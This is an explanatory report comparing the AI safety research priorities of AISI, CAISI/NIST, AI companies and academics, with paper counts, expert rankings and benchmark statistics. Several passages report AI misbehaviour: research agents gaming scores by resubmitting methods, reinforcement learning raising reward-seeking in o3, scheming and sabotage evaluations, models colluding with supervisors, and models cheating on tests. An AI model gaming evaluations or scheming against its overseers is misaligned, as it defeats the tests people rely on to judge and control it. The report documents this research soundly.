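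Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison gives the agents an advantage. Unlike the people, the agents could see how an idea performed and try again, and the winning method was the best of roughly 150. Still, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, which suggests that the human ideas added little to what the agents could come up with themselves.

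Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The study did not report any method from these attempts as a success.

In an early test on a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples, but the unfinished model had already received some alignment training.

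All of this depends on having good tests. Chen and colleagues cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, 2026), which warns that automated research can be dangerous where people cannot reliably judge it, because its errors could go unnoticed. Scalable oversight is one such area, and it is also one of the areas where companies most want help. If AI agents become good at fixing whatever people can measure, deciding what to measure will become a larger part of alignment research.

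### Evaluation and misuse

The companies' safety frameworks already tie important decisions to tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's framework therefore required stronger safeguards.

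Some thresholds are much harder to test. One of Anthropic's covers AI that could double the rate of AI progress, fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In February 2026, under an earlier version of its framework, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. But it said ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

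Tests can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways its pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended staff access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring access.

Google DeepMind's approach to misuse is fairly similar to AISI's. It tests whether a model has a dangerous capability, adds safeguards if it does, and then has a team try to break them. Because real attackers may try much harder, the team gets advantages such as full knowledge of the defences. Evaluating alignment is harder. Shah and Farquhar complain that projects in this area are usually either important or tractable, but not both. One of their compromises is to put a model in a situation, based on actual use, where it has a chance to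 commit sabotage. They expect this to catch early schemers but not very competent ones.

The companies want outside help with this testing. Anthropic's researchers argued that evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons should take place in secure laboratories, in coordination with governments. OpenAI has called for stronger public institutions to test models before release. In November 2026 it began letting four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

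### What academics work on

Academics have no official agenda, but they publish lists of open problems. One of the broadest is *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024), which lists 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. Many of the topics, such as jailbreaks, unreliable evaluations and the lack of trustworthy interpretability tools, would fit into a company's plan. Others are basic science, such as how models learn from examples in a prompt and how their abilities change with size. The paper also covers economic disruption and weak governance, which Google DeepMind left out of its plan.

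Academics and companies largely share an agenda in interpretability. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and academia co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, 2025), which called for better methods, firmer concepts and more thought about how to apply them to particular goals.

Companies and academics also agree on much of what is wrong with safeguards. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), Barez and colleagues examined unlearning, which tries to make a model forget dangerous information. The same information often has good uses, and a model may be able to combine harmless facts into something harmful. Anthropic's list likewise described unlearning as largely unsolved, and Shah and colleagues called it technically elusive.

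The difference is clearest in theoretical work. Lehalleur and colleagues argued in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that two neural networks can do equally well in training but work quite differently inside, and so behave differently in new situations. They concluded that testing cannot provide enough assurance and that alignment needs a mathematical account of how training data shapes a model. Pachocki sees much the same gap, but OpenAI expects to release another model within months and cannot wait for the theory, so it monitors its models instead.

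Shah and colleagues similarly left three areas out of their main plan because the benefits would take longer to arrive: agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems), the science of deep learning, and formal methods (which use mathematical proof to check how a system behaves). They still thought these areas were worth investing in.

Academics are also freer to question whether alignment is the right goal. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) accept that misaligned AI could be catastrophic, but point out that malicious people could misuse an AI that reliably does what people want. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this danger, although alignment need not do so in principle. They therefore consider robustness, AI control and especially good governance essential.

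However, companies influence what academics study. Google DeepMind's safety team advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. The study of automated researchers came partly from an Anthropic fellowship, and one of its three authors was at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, AISI's funding programme, for independent research and conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside frontier companies. Some company money for academic alignment research therefore passes through a government institute.

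### The agendas by research area

The table uses the same labels as the one for governments. The Anthropic column combines the company's 2025 recommendations and 2026 roadmap, and the Google DeepMind column combines that company's 2025 plan and 2026 summary. The OpenAI column draws on the company's 2026 statements. Anwar and colleagues' list stands in for academic agendas.

| Research area | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anwar and colleagues |
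|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Own item | Own item | Own item | Own item |
| Standards | Part | Part | Part | Part |
| Safeguards against misuse | Own item | Own item | Own item | Own item |
| Alignment | Own item | Own item | Own item | Own item |
| Interpretability | Own item | Own item | Part | Own item |
| Scalable oversight | Own item | Own item | Part | Part |
| Effects on society | Part | Part | Part | Own item |

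OpenAI's entry for scalable oversight could be higher, because the company uses AI to grade other models' behaviour and monitor their reasoning. But Pachocki presents the grading as part of alignment training and the monitoring as a way to check the results.

Every company treats evaluation and misuse as major subjects, as governments do. Companies give more attention than governments to alignment, interpretability and scalable oversight. This gap is much wider for CAISSI than for AISI, although AISI gives interpretability less prominence than Anthropic or Google DeepMind does. Governments give more attention to standards, which companies mostly mention when explaining what they want the rest of the industry to do.

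## What papers, citations and expert rankings show about the difference

Several researchers have counted papers to find out what organisations work on, and one team asked experts to rank research areas. The counts support the idea that companies and academics concentrate on alignment and interpretability. But they also show that companies publish a lot of evaluation work, and that companies and universities neglect many of the same subjects. None of the studies counts government research separately.

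### What companies published up to 2024

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, from January 2022 to July 2024, about developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. It put each paper in the category that fitted best.

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
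| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

The category "enhancing human feedback" covers much of alignment training and scalable oversight, including debate. It and mechanistic interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers, more than five times as many as safety evaluations, which fits the usual view of company research.

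That picture partly reflects what Delaney and colleagues counted. They left out research on fixing systems already in use, technical tools for governing AI, and ways of making society more resilient, such as using AI to strengthen cyber defences. Governments do a good deal of this work, and the count would also miss any done by companies.

The search also missed papers because it covered only papers that a company linked to on its website and papers with certain keywords in the title and a first author from the company. When Stein-Perlman (2024) shared the count in *IAPS*, a LessWrong forum post, the Google DeepMind researcher Arthur Conmy replied that it missed about half of his company's interpretability output. The count included Anthropic's short "Circuits Updates" because Anthropic's website called them papers, but it left out Google DeepMind blog posts that Conmy thought were just as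 good. He also objected that almost any paper on aligning a model after its initial training could qualify as "enhancing human feedback".

Delaney accepted that the search had limits, but didn't want to add papers for only one company. Adding all seven items that Conmy listed as missing would bring interpretability to 26, still behind human feedback, so his objections don't change the order of the top categories. But the exact shares are not very reliable. The first version, which IAPS still describes on its website, had only 61 papers because errors in the code made it miss many others.

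### How companies compare with universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Most came from searching titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, an open research database, for terms such as "language model". Others were papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

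To find the safety papers, Strauss and colleagues searched for words such as "safety", "alignment", "bias" and "testing". They then used an OpenAI model to pick out the 1,178 matching papers that were actually about safety or reliability. The model also sorted each paper into one of eight categories, based only on the paper's title and abstract.

Universities produced 795 of these papers and companies 383, or about a third. Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI got half a paper and half the citations. By this measure, universities published more safety papers than companies, 438 to 255, but safety made up a slightly smaller share of their research on generative AI, about 12% compared with 16%.

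Companies had a much bigger lead in citations. Their papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. After adjusting for topic, company papers still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%.

Citations measure influence rather than effort, and a few famous papers can dominate the totals. Strauss and colleagues' data left out the citations to OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations, more than the 8,127 they recorded for all of Anthropic's research. Correcting the error would widen the companies' lead but make it depend even more on one paper.

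#### Before and after release

The main finding of *Real-World Gaps* is that company safety research increasingly focuses on the period before a model's release. Most of it concerns alignment or testing and evaluation. Companies published little about policy, AI agents or the risks of products in use. Ethics and bias were much more prominent in university research.

The categories exaggerate this finding. Strauss and colleagues called one of them "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)", so every alignment paper counted as research on the period before release. Several papers on persuasion and sycophancy were classified under alignment and other categories, although the definitions placed those subjects under risks after release. Papers on testing gave a fairer comparison. Only about 15–35% of them dealt substantively with what happens after release, but the proportion was roughly the same for companies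 and universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched for words related to high-risk uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, hallucinations and copyright. They found matches in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. These are shares of all generative AI research, and many of the matching papers were not about safety. For example, only 18% of the finance papers were about safety.

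The gap between companies and universities varied a lot by subject. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation and companies published eight. On accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, universities published 28 and companies 24, even though universities published more than twice as many papers overall. Companies have an obvious reason to study accuracy, because inaccurate answers make their products worse. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" risks after release, but by their own figures universities do only slightly better.

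#### What gets into academic conferences

A much larger count gives a better idea of academic priorities. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used AI models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%.

Of the 2,182 safety papers, 761 were about interpretability, 422 about red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) and 398 about alignment training. Together these made up 72%. Another 113 were about scalable oversight, but only 11 were about evaluating dangerous capabilities, and only one was mainly about biological risks. Silva didn't separate companies from universities, but conferences are a major outlet for academics, and tests of dangerous capabilities are central to the work of AISI and CAISI (the earlier name of CAISSI).

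Silva's count reflects what people submit to conferences and what reviewers accept. It is a much weaker guide to how much of this testing takes place, because companies often report their tests in the documentation for a new model, and government institutes publish their own reports.

Silva's data also suggest that the focus on models in the laboratory extends well beyond companies. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, while only 1.1% included studies of people and 0.8% used evidence from systems in use. Silva's main concern is that safety researchers overlook racial harm. None of the 2,182 abstracts named Black communities, partly because Silva classified most work on social bias as AI ethics rather than safety. But only three of 254 papers focused on race described the harm in the language of safety, and that result doesn't depend on how Silva classified the papers.

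Academic safety research includes much more work on effects on society if AI ethics is counted as part of it. Safety papers and ethics papers have little to do with each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used an AI model to score 3,555 papers on whether they engaged with the other field and tried to combine the two. The model put 95% of them in the "disengagement" group.

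### Subjects that companies and academics both neglect

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) are concerned that people who rely on AI assistants may become addicted to them or lose abilities because they leave the work to AI (deskilling). To see how much attention these risks get, they searched for keywords in technical reports and other documents about seven model families (GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Qwen, Grok and DeepSeek).

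The documents covered 2022 to 2025. Companies discussed discrimination and hate speech from the beginning and paid more attention to cyberattacks and weapons in the last two years. They wrote far less about mental health or human thinking.

Chalkidis and Søgaard then searched papers from leading AI conferences. The number of safety papers rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025, when they made up roughly 12% of the total. The most common subjects were false information and discrimination, followed by malicious use, then harmful content. Only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 were about cognitive and mental health. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

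Chalkidis and Søgaard's safety total for 2025 is much higher than Silva's 1,282, although the two studies cover many of the same conferences. This is probably mainly because they define safety differently. Chalkidis and Søgaard include work on factual errors and hate speech, while Silva counts mainly work on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. A claim about the share of research devoted to "safety" therefore means little without a definition.

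Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the pattern:

- **Regulation.** Companies have to obey the law, so they work on risks that the law covers.
- **Commercial incentives.** Companies want products that customers find useful, trustworthy and comfortable to use.
- **Tangibility.** A violent image is easy to recognise, while dependence on AI develops over many conversations.
- **Easier problems.** Researchers under pressure to publish prefer subjects where they can expect progress, such as those with existing test data.
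- **Industry influence.** Companies have the money, computing power and talent, so academics tend to follow their lead.

They say this list is based largely on their own perception, and they did not test it. Industry influence could explain only part of why companies and academics overlook the same risks, because the universities in Strauss and colleagues' sample published much more on ethics and bias than the companies did. How tangible a risk is may matter to governments too, since NIST tells its AI testing centre to focus on "demonstrable risks".

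AISI is a partial exception to this neglect because it studies dependence on AI and attachment to chatbots. It doesn't need customers to keep using a chatbot, whereas a company may lose money if they use it less.

*Brainrot* is less useful for comparing governments and companies on alignment because its categories leave out alignment, interpretability and loss of control. It also counted any mention of a risk in company documents, and a sentence in a model's documentation is much weaker evidence of a priority than a research project.

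### Did companies neglect what the 2024 study predicted?

Delaney and colleagues also considered how each type of research would affect a company's reputation, regulation and the usefulness of its products. They predicted that three areas with few or no papers would remain unattractive to companies: model organisms of misalignment, multi-agent safety and safety by design.

Nobody seems to have repeated their count for 2025 and 2026, so individual papers and plans are the best test of the forecast. It was wrong about model organisms but probably right about safety by design and, on thinner evidence, about multi-agent safety.

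Model organisms are AI systems that researchers deliberately build with a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, to study it. Delaney and colleagues thought companies would avoid this work because it wouldn't improve their products and could alarm the public, lead to regulation, or provide evidence against them in court.

By 2026, however, Anthropic regularly planted flaws in models as part of its research, as AuditBench shows. Delaney and colleagues had warned that Anthropic might be an exception because its researchers pioneered the method.

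OpenAI has done related work with Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a September 2025 project in which the two evaluated existing frontier models for early signs of scheming. In a July 2026 paper, which comes close to a model organism experiment, researchers made versions of OpenAI's o3 believe that their grader and their users wanted different things, then tested which side the models took. They found that the kind of reinforcement learning companies use on their products increases reward-seeking. Neither project suggests that OpenAI avoids publicity about misalignment.

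Multi-agent safety deals with risks from AI systems interacting, such as two models colluding when one is supposed to supervise the other. Delaney and colleagues expected it to become more relevant as companies built more agents. But they thought companies might still avoid researching it, because it is hard to tell whose product is to blame when several systems fail together. In 2025, Google DeepMind left these risks out of its main safety plan. Only 19 of the 2,182 conference papers Silva reviewed, from all types of institution, were mainly about multi-agent safety.

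The zero in the 2024 table was too low even then, because DeepMind already had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems and had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for traits such as cooperation. The search missed this work, partly because titles such as "Melting Pot 2.0" contained none of the keywords.

Safety by design means developing alternatives to current AI that would be safer from the start, for instance because engineers could prove mathematically how a system will behave. It could take years to produce results, which is why Google DeepMind left similar research out of its main 2025 plan. The British government has funded the area through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency rather than AISI, putting £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI.

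Companies had published no papers on AI control by mid-2024, but Delaney and colleagues correctly expected them to take it up if outside researchers showed that it was promising. Redwood Research, a non-profit, developed the approach, and by 2025 Google DeepMind had made it the fallback in its safety plan. Companies' neglect of a research area can therefore be temporary if others do the early work.

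### What experts would fund

Counts show where research is happening, but not where more would help. For the expert survey, O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate areas they knew well, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents used a scale from 1 to 5. For importance, they rated how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers and multiplied them:

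**promise = average importance × average tractability**

Three people rated evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, giving them an average of 4.67 for importance and 4.33 for tractability. The resulting promise score of 20.2 out of 25 ranked second.

Only three people rated the area, so its rank is fragile. If one of them had rated its importance one point lower, its score would have been 18.8 and it would have come fifth. The ranking covers 76 of the 105 areas because O'Brien and colleagues left out those that too few people had rated.

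| Area | Rank | Promise | Who works on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 1 | 21.3 | AISI, companies, academics |
| CBRN evaluations | 2 | 20.2 | AISI, CAISI, companies |
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 3 | 20.2 | AISI, companies |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 19.7 | AISI, companies, academics |
| Cyber evaluations | 5 | 19.1 | AISI, CAISI, companies |
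| Multi-agent evaluations | 7 | 18.4 | Few in any group |
| Testing and applying interpretability | 13 | 17.5 | Companies, academics |
| Model organisms | 22 | 15.7 | Mainly Anthropic |
| Debate | 32 | 14.4 | AISI, Google DeepMind |
| Analysing features and circuits inside models | 60 | 10.9 | Companies, academics |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 69 | 8.7 | Companies |

The top five look more like AISI's agenda than like the papers that companies and academics publish. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities ranked very high, although they made up only 0.5% of the safety papers in Silva's count. Training models on feedback from other AI models, a common method at companies, ranked near the bottom. Within interpretability, respondents favoured testing whether methods work and applying them, but were less keen on detailed analysis of a model's components.

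Of the 43 people who answered questions about their background, only one worked mainly for a government and about half were academics, so government staff didn't produce this result. Academics may therefore publish few papers on dangerous capabilities more because of limited access to models, or what conferences accept, than because they think the work is unimportant. However, respondents chose which areas to rate, so people who work on evaluations may have favoured their own field.

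The questions also put some areas at a disadvantage. An extra $10 million would make little difference where companies already spend heavily, which may explain part of the low score for training on AI feedback. But that area also scored only 3.1 for importance, so company spending isn't the only reason. The two-year limit disadvantages theory, including much of what AISI's Alignment Team wants to fund. Debate, for example, scored 4.1 for importance but only 3.5 for tractability.

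### A small sample of government publications

There seems to be no count of government safety research comparable to those for companies and universities. As a rough substitute, the table below sorts 19 publications that AISI, CAISI or their predecessors released from 2024 to October 2026. Each publication is in one category, based on its main research question, and papers about how to test models are grouped with standards. The sample excludes agendas, partnership announcements and joint work by the two bodies, and it is neither complete nor random.

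| Research area | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 3 | 3 |
| Standards and testing methods | 5 | 4 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 2 | 0 |
| Alignment | 0 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 0 |
| Scalable oversight | 1 | 0 |
| Effects on society | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 7 |

The AI Security Institute's three evaluations are its November 2025 tests of Claude models, RealityTest, released in June 2026, and its October 2026 test of whether coding agents could rebuild a biological AI tool. RealityTest measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask.

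The publications on standards and methods begin with AISI's September 2024 lessons from writing question-and-answer tests. They also include a checklist for building tests of AI agents, some of AISI's evaluation software, its October 2026 proposals for best practice, and a review by AISI and others of 445 benchmarks. The review, which AISI presented at NeurIPS in 2025, found that popular benchmarks often fail to measure what they are supposed to. This is a problem because 94% of the field's conference papers rely on automated metrics.

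Both safeguards papers are about removing harmful material from training data, one for language models and the other for protein models. The other two publications are AISI's May 2026 report on whether AI will become harder to oversee and a 2024 study of whether people want AI to be more human-like.

CAISI's evaluations are NIST's tests of several DeepSeek models, its April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and an article in NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* on competitions to attack AI systems. The other four publications are draft guidance for developers on misuse, an account of how models cheat on tests, a report in which NIST argues that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model when they analyse results, and a report on how organisations monitor AI after release. Strauss and colleagues found that companies and universities largely ignored monitoring after release.

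All seven of CAISI's publications and eight of AISI's twelve fall under evaluation and standards. Two of those eight could be classified differently. AISI's tests of Claude looked for misaligned behaviour, so they could count as alignment research, and RealityTest could count as research on society. Moving both would reduce AISI's share to half. The usual description of government research therefore fits CAISI's publications in this sample much better than AISI's.

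The zero for alignment understates AISI's work, because the sample leaves out tools AISI has built for research on AI control, such as ControlArena. AISI also pays outside researchers to work on alignment, and their papers would normally count as academic research.

### What the counts miss

Companies have several reasons not to publish safety research. Delaney and colleagues point out that some of it could help competitors build more capable models, and that details of a defence can help attackers get round it. That risk makes companies especially likely to keep robustness work secret, so they probably do more to prevent misuse than their papers show. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications on generative AI fell sharply between 2023 and 2024. The company may have published less partly to keep results from competitors, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that it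 did less research.

AISI keeps its research on dual-use science secret, and NIST asks its AI testing centre to work with the intelligence services on evaluations. Most of what the two bodies withhold is probably about testing and misuse, so their publications may understate how much they focus on those areas.

A count of papers can also give a short research update as much weight as a project that took a large team months and a great deal of computing power. Dividing the credit between authors doesn't solve this, because an author who did most of the work gets the same share as one who commented on a draft. Stein-Perlman called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality and can miss valuable work that isn't a paper. It would leave out Inspect, AISI's software toolkit for evaluating models.

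## How the measurement tradition of standards agencies shapes government evaluation work

All seven CAISI publications in that sample were about evaluation and standards, partly because the centre is part of NIST. NIST has been a measurement agency since 1901, when Congress founded it as the National Bureau of Standards. It calibrates instruments, accredits laboratories and sells samples of known composition that laboratories use to check their equipment. Its AI staff have brought the same habits to language models. This history explains a good deal about how the US government tests AI, but less about why governments test AI at all, since Britain's AISI has many of the same concerns without that history.

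### What a standards agency does

A city that wants to know whether its tap water contains too much lead must first define what to measure. "The lead in the water" could mean several things, because water that has stood in the pipes overnight usually contains more lead than water from a tap that has run for several minutes, and filtering a sample removes lead particles. The same problem affects a claim that an AI model is good at mathematical reasoning. Keller, Steed and Bergman point out in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's blog, that the test behind such a claim may only measure how accurately the model answers maths problems. A model could do well partly by remembering similar problems.

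The next step is to check that the test measures what it should, a property that AI evaluators call construct validity. A chemist checks that the instrument responds to lead and not to another metal. In AI evaluation, a multiple-choice biology exam may test only a model's textbook knowledge, when the evaluators wanted to know whether the model could help someone in a laboratory.

A laboratory also has to state the uncertainty in its measurements. If the legal limit is 10 micrograms of lead per litre and the result is 9, give or take 2, the city can't be confident that its water complies. AI developers often compare models by a single score, and Keller and colleagues complain that some reports leave out even basic error bars.

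Results should also be comparable between laboratories. Two laboratories that test the same water for lead should get nearly the same answer, and each can check its equipment on a reference sample with a known lead content. With AI, two teams can get different scores for the same model because one worded the questions better or gave the model more attempts.

The closest equivalent to a reference sample in AI evaluation is a shared set of test questions. A reference sample still works after a chemist publishes exactly what it contains, but once test questions are public, a developer may train a model on them, deliberately or not, which raises its score without making it more capable. NIST is responding by keeping some data private. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the agency's new AI Technology Evaluation will grade models on exclusive data in selected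 areas.

Finally, NIST helps turn agreed practice into voluntary standards. It usually publishes a draft, asks for comments and then revises it. A January 2026 NIST report describes the American approach to standards as "private sector-led" and lists innovation, competition, reduced harm and public trust among the goals of AI standards.

Voluntary practices can gain force when a large buyer or a regulator adopts them. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support AI evaluation during procurement. Under Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are already expected to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible.

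### From open questions to guidance

Keller, Steed and Bergman's post is mostly a list of questions that CAISI thought the field had not answered. Some are about whether tests are valid, such as how well pre-release tests predict what happens after release. Others are about how to interpret the results, including what human performance to compare a model with. A third group is about measurement in real use, such as how to tell whether a safeguard reduces harm.

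One question CAISI studies is when a model's reasoning and internal activity can give more reliable measurements than its outputs alone. Interpretability researchers at companies work on much the same problem, but CAISI has the narrower aim of improving measurement, which doesn't require a full explanation of how the model works.

As the post's title suggests, CAISI also presents measurement as a way to speed up innovation. Businesses are more likely to buy AI if they can trust claims about its performance. The same test can therefore serve both safety and commerce, which probably makes measurement easier to defend when a government's priorities change.

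In January 2026, CAISI published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, in which software or another model grades the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST says such tests cannot meet every objective but are useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. The draft's advice on uncertainty applies methods from physical measurement directly to AI testing, drawing on NIST Technical Note 1900, the agency's general guide to measurement uncertainty.

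NIST's approach has also spread abroad. In December 2025, CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego where members of the international network of government institutes discussed automated evaluations. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. NIST added that CAISI would keep advocating for American interests in the network, so CAISI's motives were not purely scientific.

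*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the American draft and is aimed at outside evaluators. It tells them to decide why they are testing, define what they want to measure, and only then look for a benchmark. It also tells them to check whether the benchmark is too easy to separate the best models and whether the models might have trained on it.

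The network's advice on comparability is more flexible than a chemist's would be. It tells evaluators to always grade different models' answers in the same way, but says they may need to give each model different instructions to find the most it can do, because a prompt that suits one model may understate what another can do.

The network also warns that if software has to grade the answers, evaluators may drift towards testing skills that software can grade and away from what they originally cared about. It recommends checking automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample.

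This warning applies to the guidance itself, which mostly covers tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of how they tend to behave, attacks on safeguards, and studies of uplift. The network says it started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run those first. Questions about behaviour matter most for alignment, but the ten governments have yet to agree on guidance for them.

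Some of NIST's work supports tailored tests rather than uniform ones. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) proposes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments out of smaller "events". This is sensible because a hospital and a bank need to know different things about a chatbot. But the more each organisation adapts its tests, the harder it becomes to compare their results.

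### What a score of 60% means

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The evaluator wants to know how well it would do on questions of this kind in general, and treats the 100 questions as a random sample of them. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

**√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points**

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from about 50% to 70%.

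Now suppose the evaluator asks the same 100 questions five times and the average is still 60%. The 500 answers cover only 100 different questions, so they can't be treated as independent. If the model answered each question the same way every time, the last four runs would add no information. Treating all 500 answers as independent would nonetheless reduce the standard error to √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 points.

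Most models are somewhere between perfectly consistent and completely random. Imagine one that always gets 44 of the questions right, always gets 24 wrong, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 32. Its expected score is 60. The correct standard error for questions of this kind is:

**√((B + W/k) / n)**

Here *n* is the number of questions and *k* is the number of runs. *B* measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and *W* measures how much its results vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. For this model, *B* is 0.16 and *W* is 0.08. Extra runs reduce only the part of the error that comes from *W*.

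| Method and claim | One run | Five runs | Very many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct error for these 100 questions | 2.8 points | 1.3 points | Almost 0 |
| Correct error for questions of this kind | 4.9 points | 4.2 points | 4.0 points |
| Naive calculation | 4.9 points | 2.2 points | Almost 0 |

With five runs, the naive figure is too large for a claim about these particular questions and much too small for a claim about the wider kind of task. The evaluator would need about 500 different questions to reduce the error for the wider claim to 2.2 points.

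This could affect a safety decision. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model whose true success rate on a type of cyberattack is above 55%. The naive interval, about 56% to 64%, lies entirely above that threshold, but the correct interval, about 52% to 68%, includes it, so the model might not need the safeguards.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all similar questions. They tested 22 frontier models on three popular benchmarks to show how the choice of measure affects the results. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a company could truthfully report that its model did better on a test without having shown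 that it is better at that kind of work.

They recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI testing. Roughly, the method estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. It can give narrower intervals than simple averaging but relies on more assumptions.

It also helps evaluators find problems with a benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes only a weak relationship between question writers' difficulty ratings for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and how difficult the questions were for models. On another benchmark, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. These averages don't show that the models' results on any one table problem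 were more consistent from run to run than their results on any one logic problem.

In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University argued that NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks should put more emphasis on measuring reliability as well as accuracy. This includes testing whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with small changes in wording, and can predict when it is likely to fail. They drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models and found that reliability had improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy had risen steadily.

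Two agents with the same average score can need very different precautions. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its owner can avoid giving it those tasks, but that doesn't work if it fails on different tasks each time. An average score also counts all failures equally, although putting a result in the wrong format matters much less than deleting a company's database. The Princeton researchers wanted evaluators to report the worst failures too, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power.

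### AISI's evaluation science

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has different origins but identified similar problems. It grew out of concern about advanced AI and hired many of its specialists from industry and university laboratories. In its research agenda, it complained that AI testers had no agreed methods or vocabulary, used immature tools and analysed their data haphazardly.

AISI's Science of Evaluations team checks the institute's own tests and studies whether common choices in evaluation affect the results. It planned to release a statistical package for tests with little data and to build tools for examining how an agent behaved, not only whether it succeeded. It also wanted to predict how much better an agent would do with more computing power during a task. That matters because a criminal group or a hostile state might spend much more on an attack than an evaluator can spend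 on a test.

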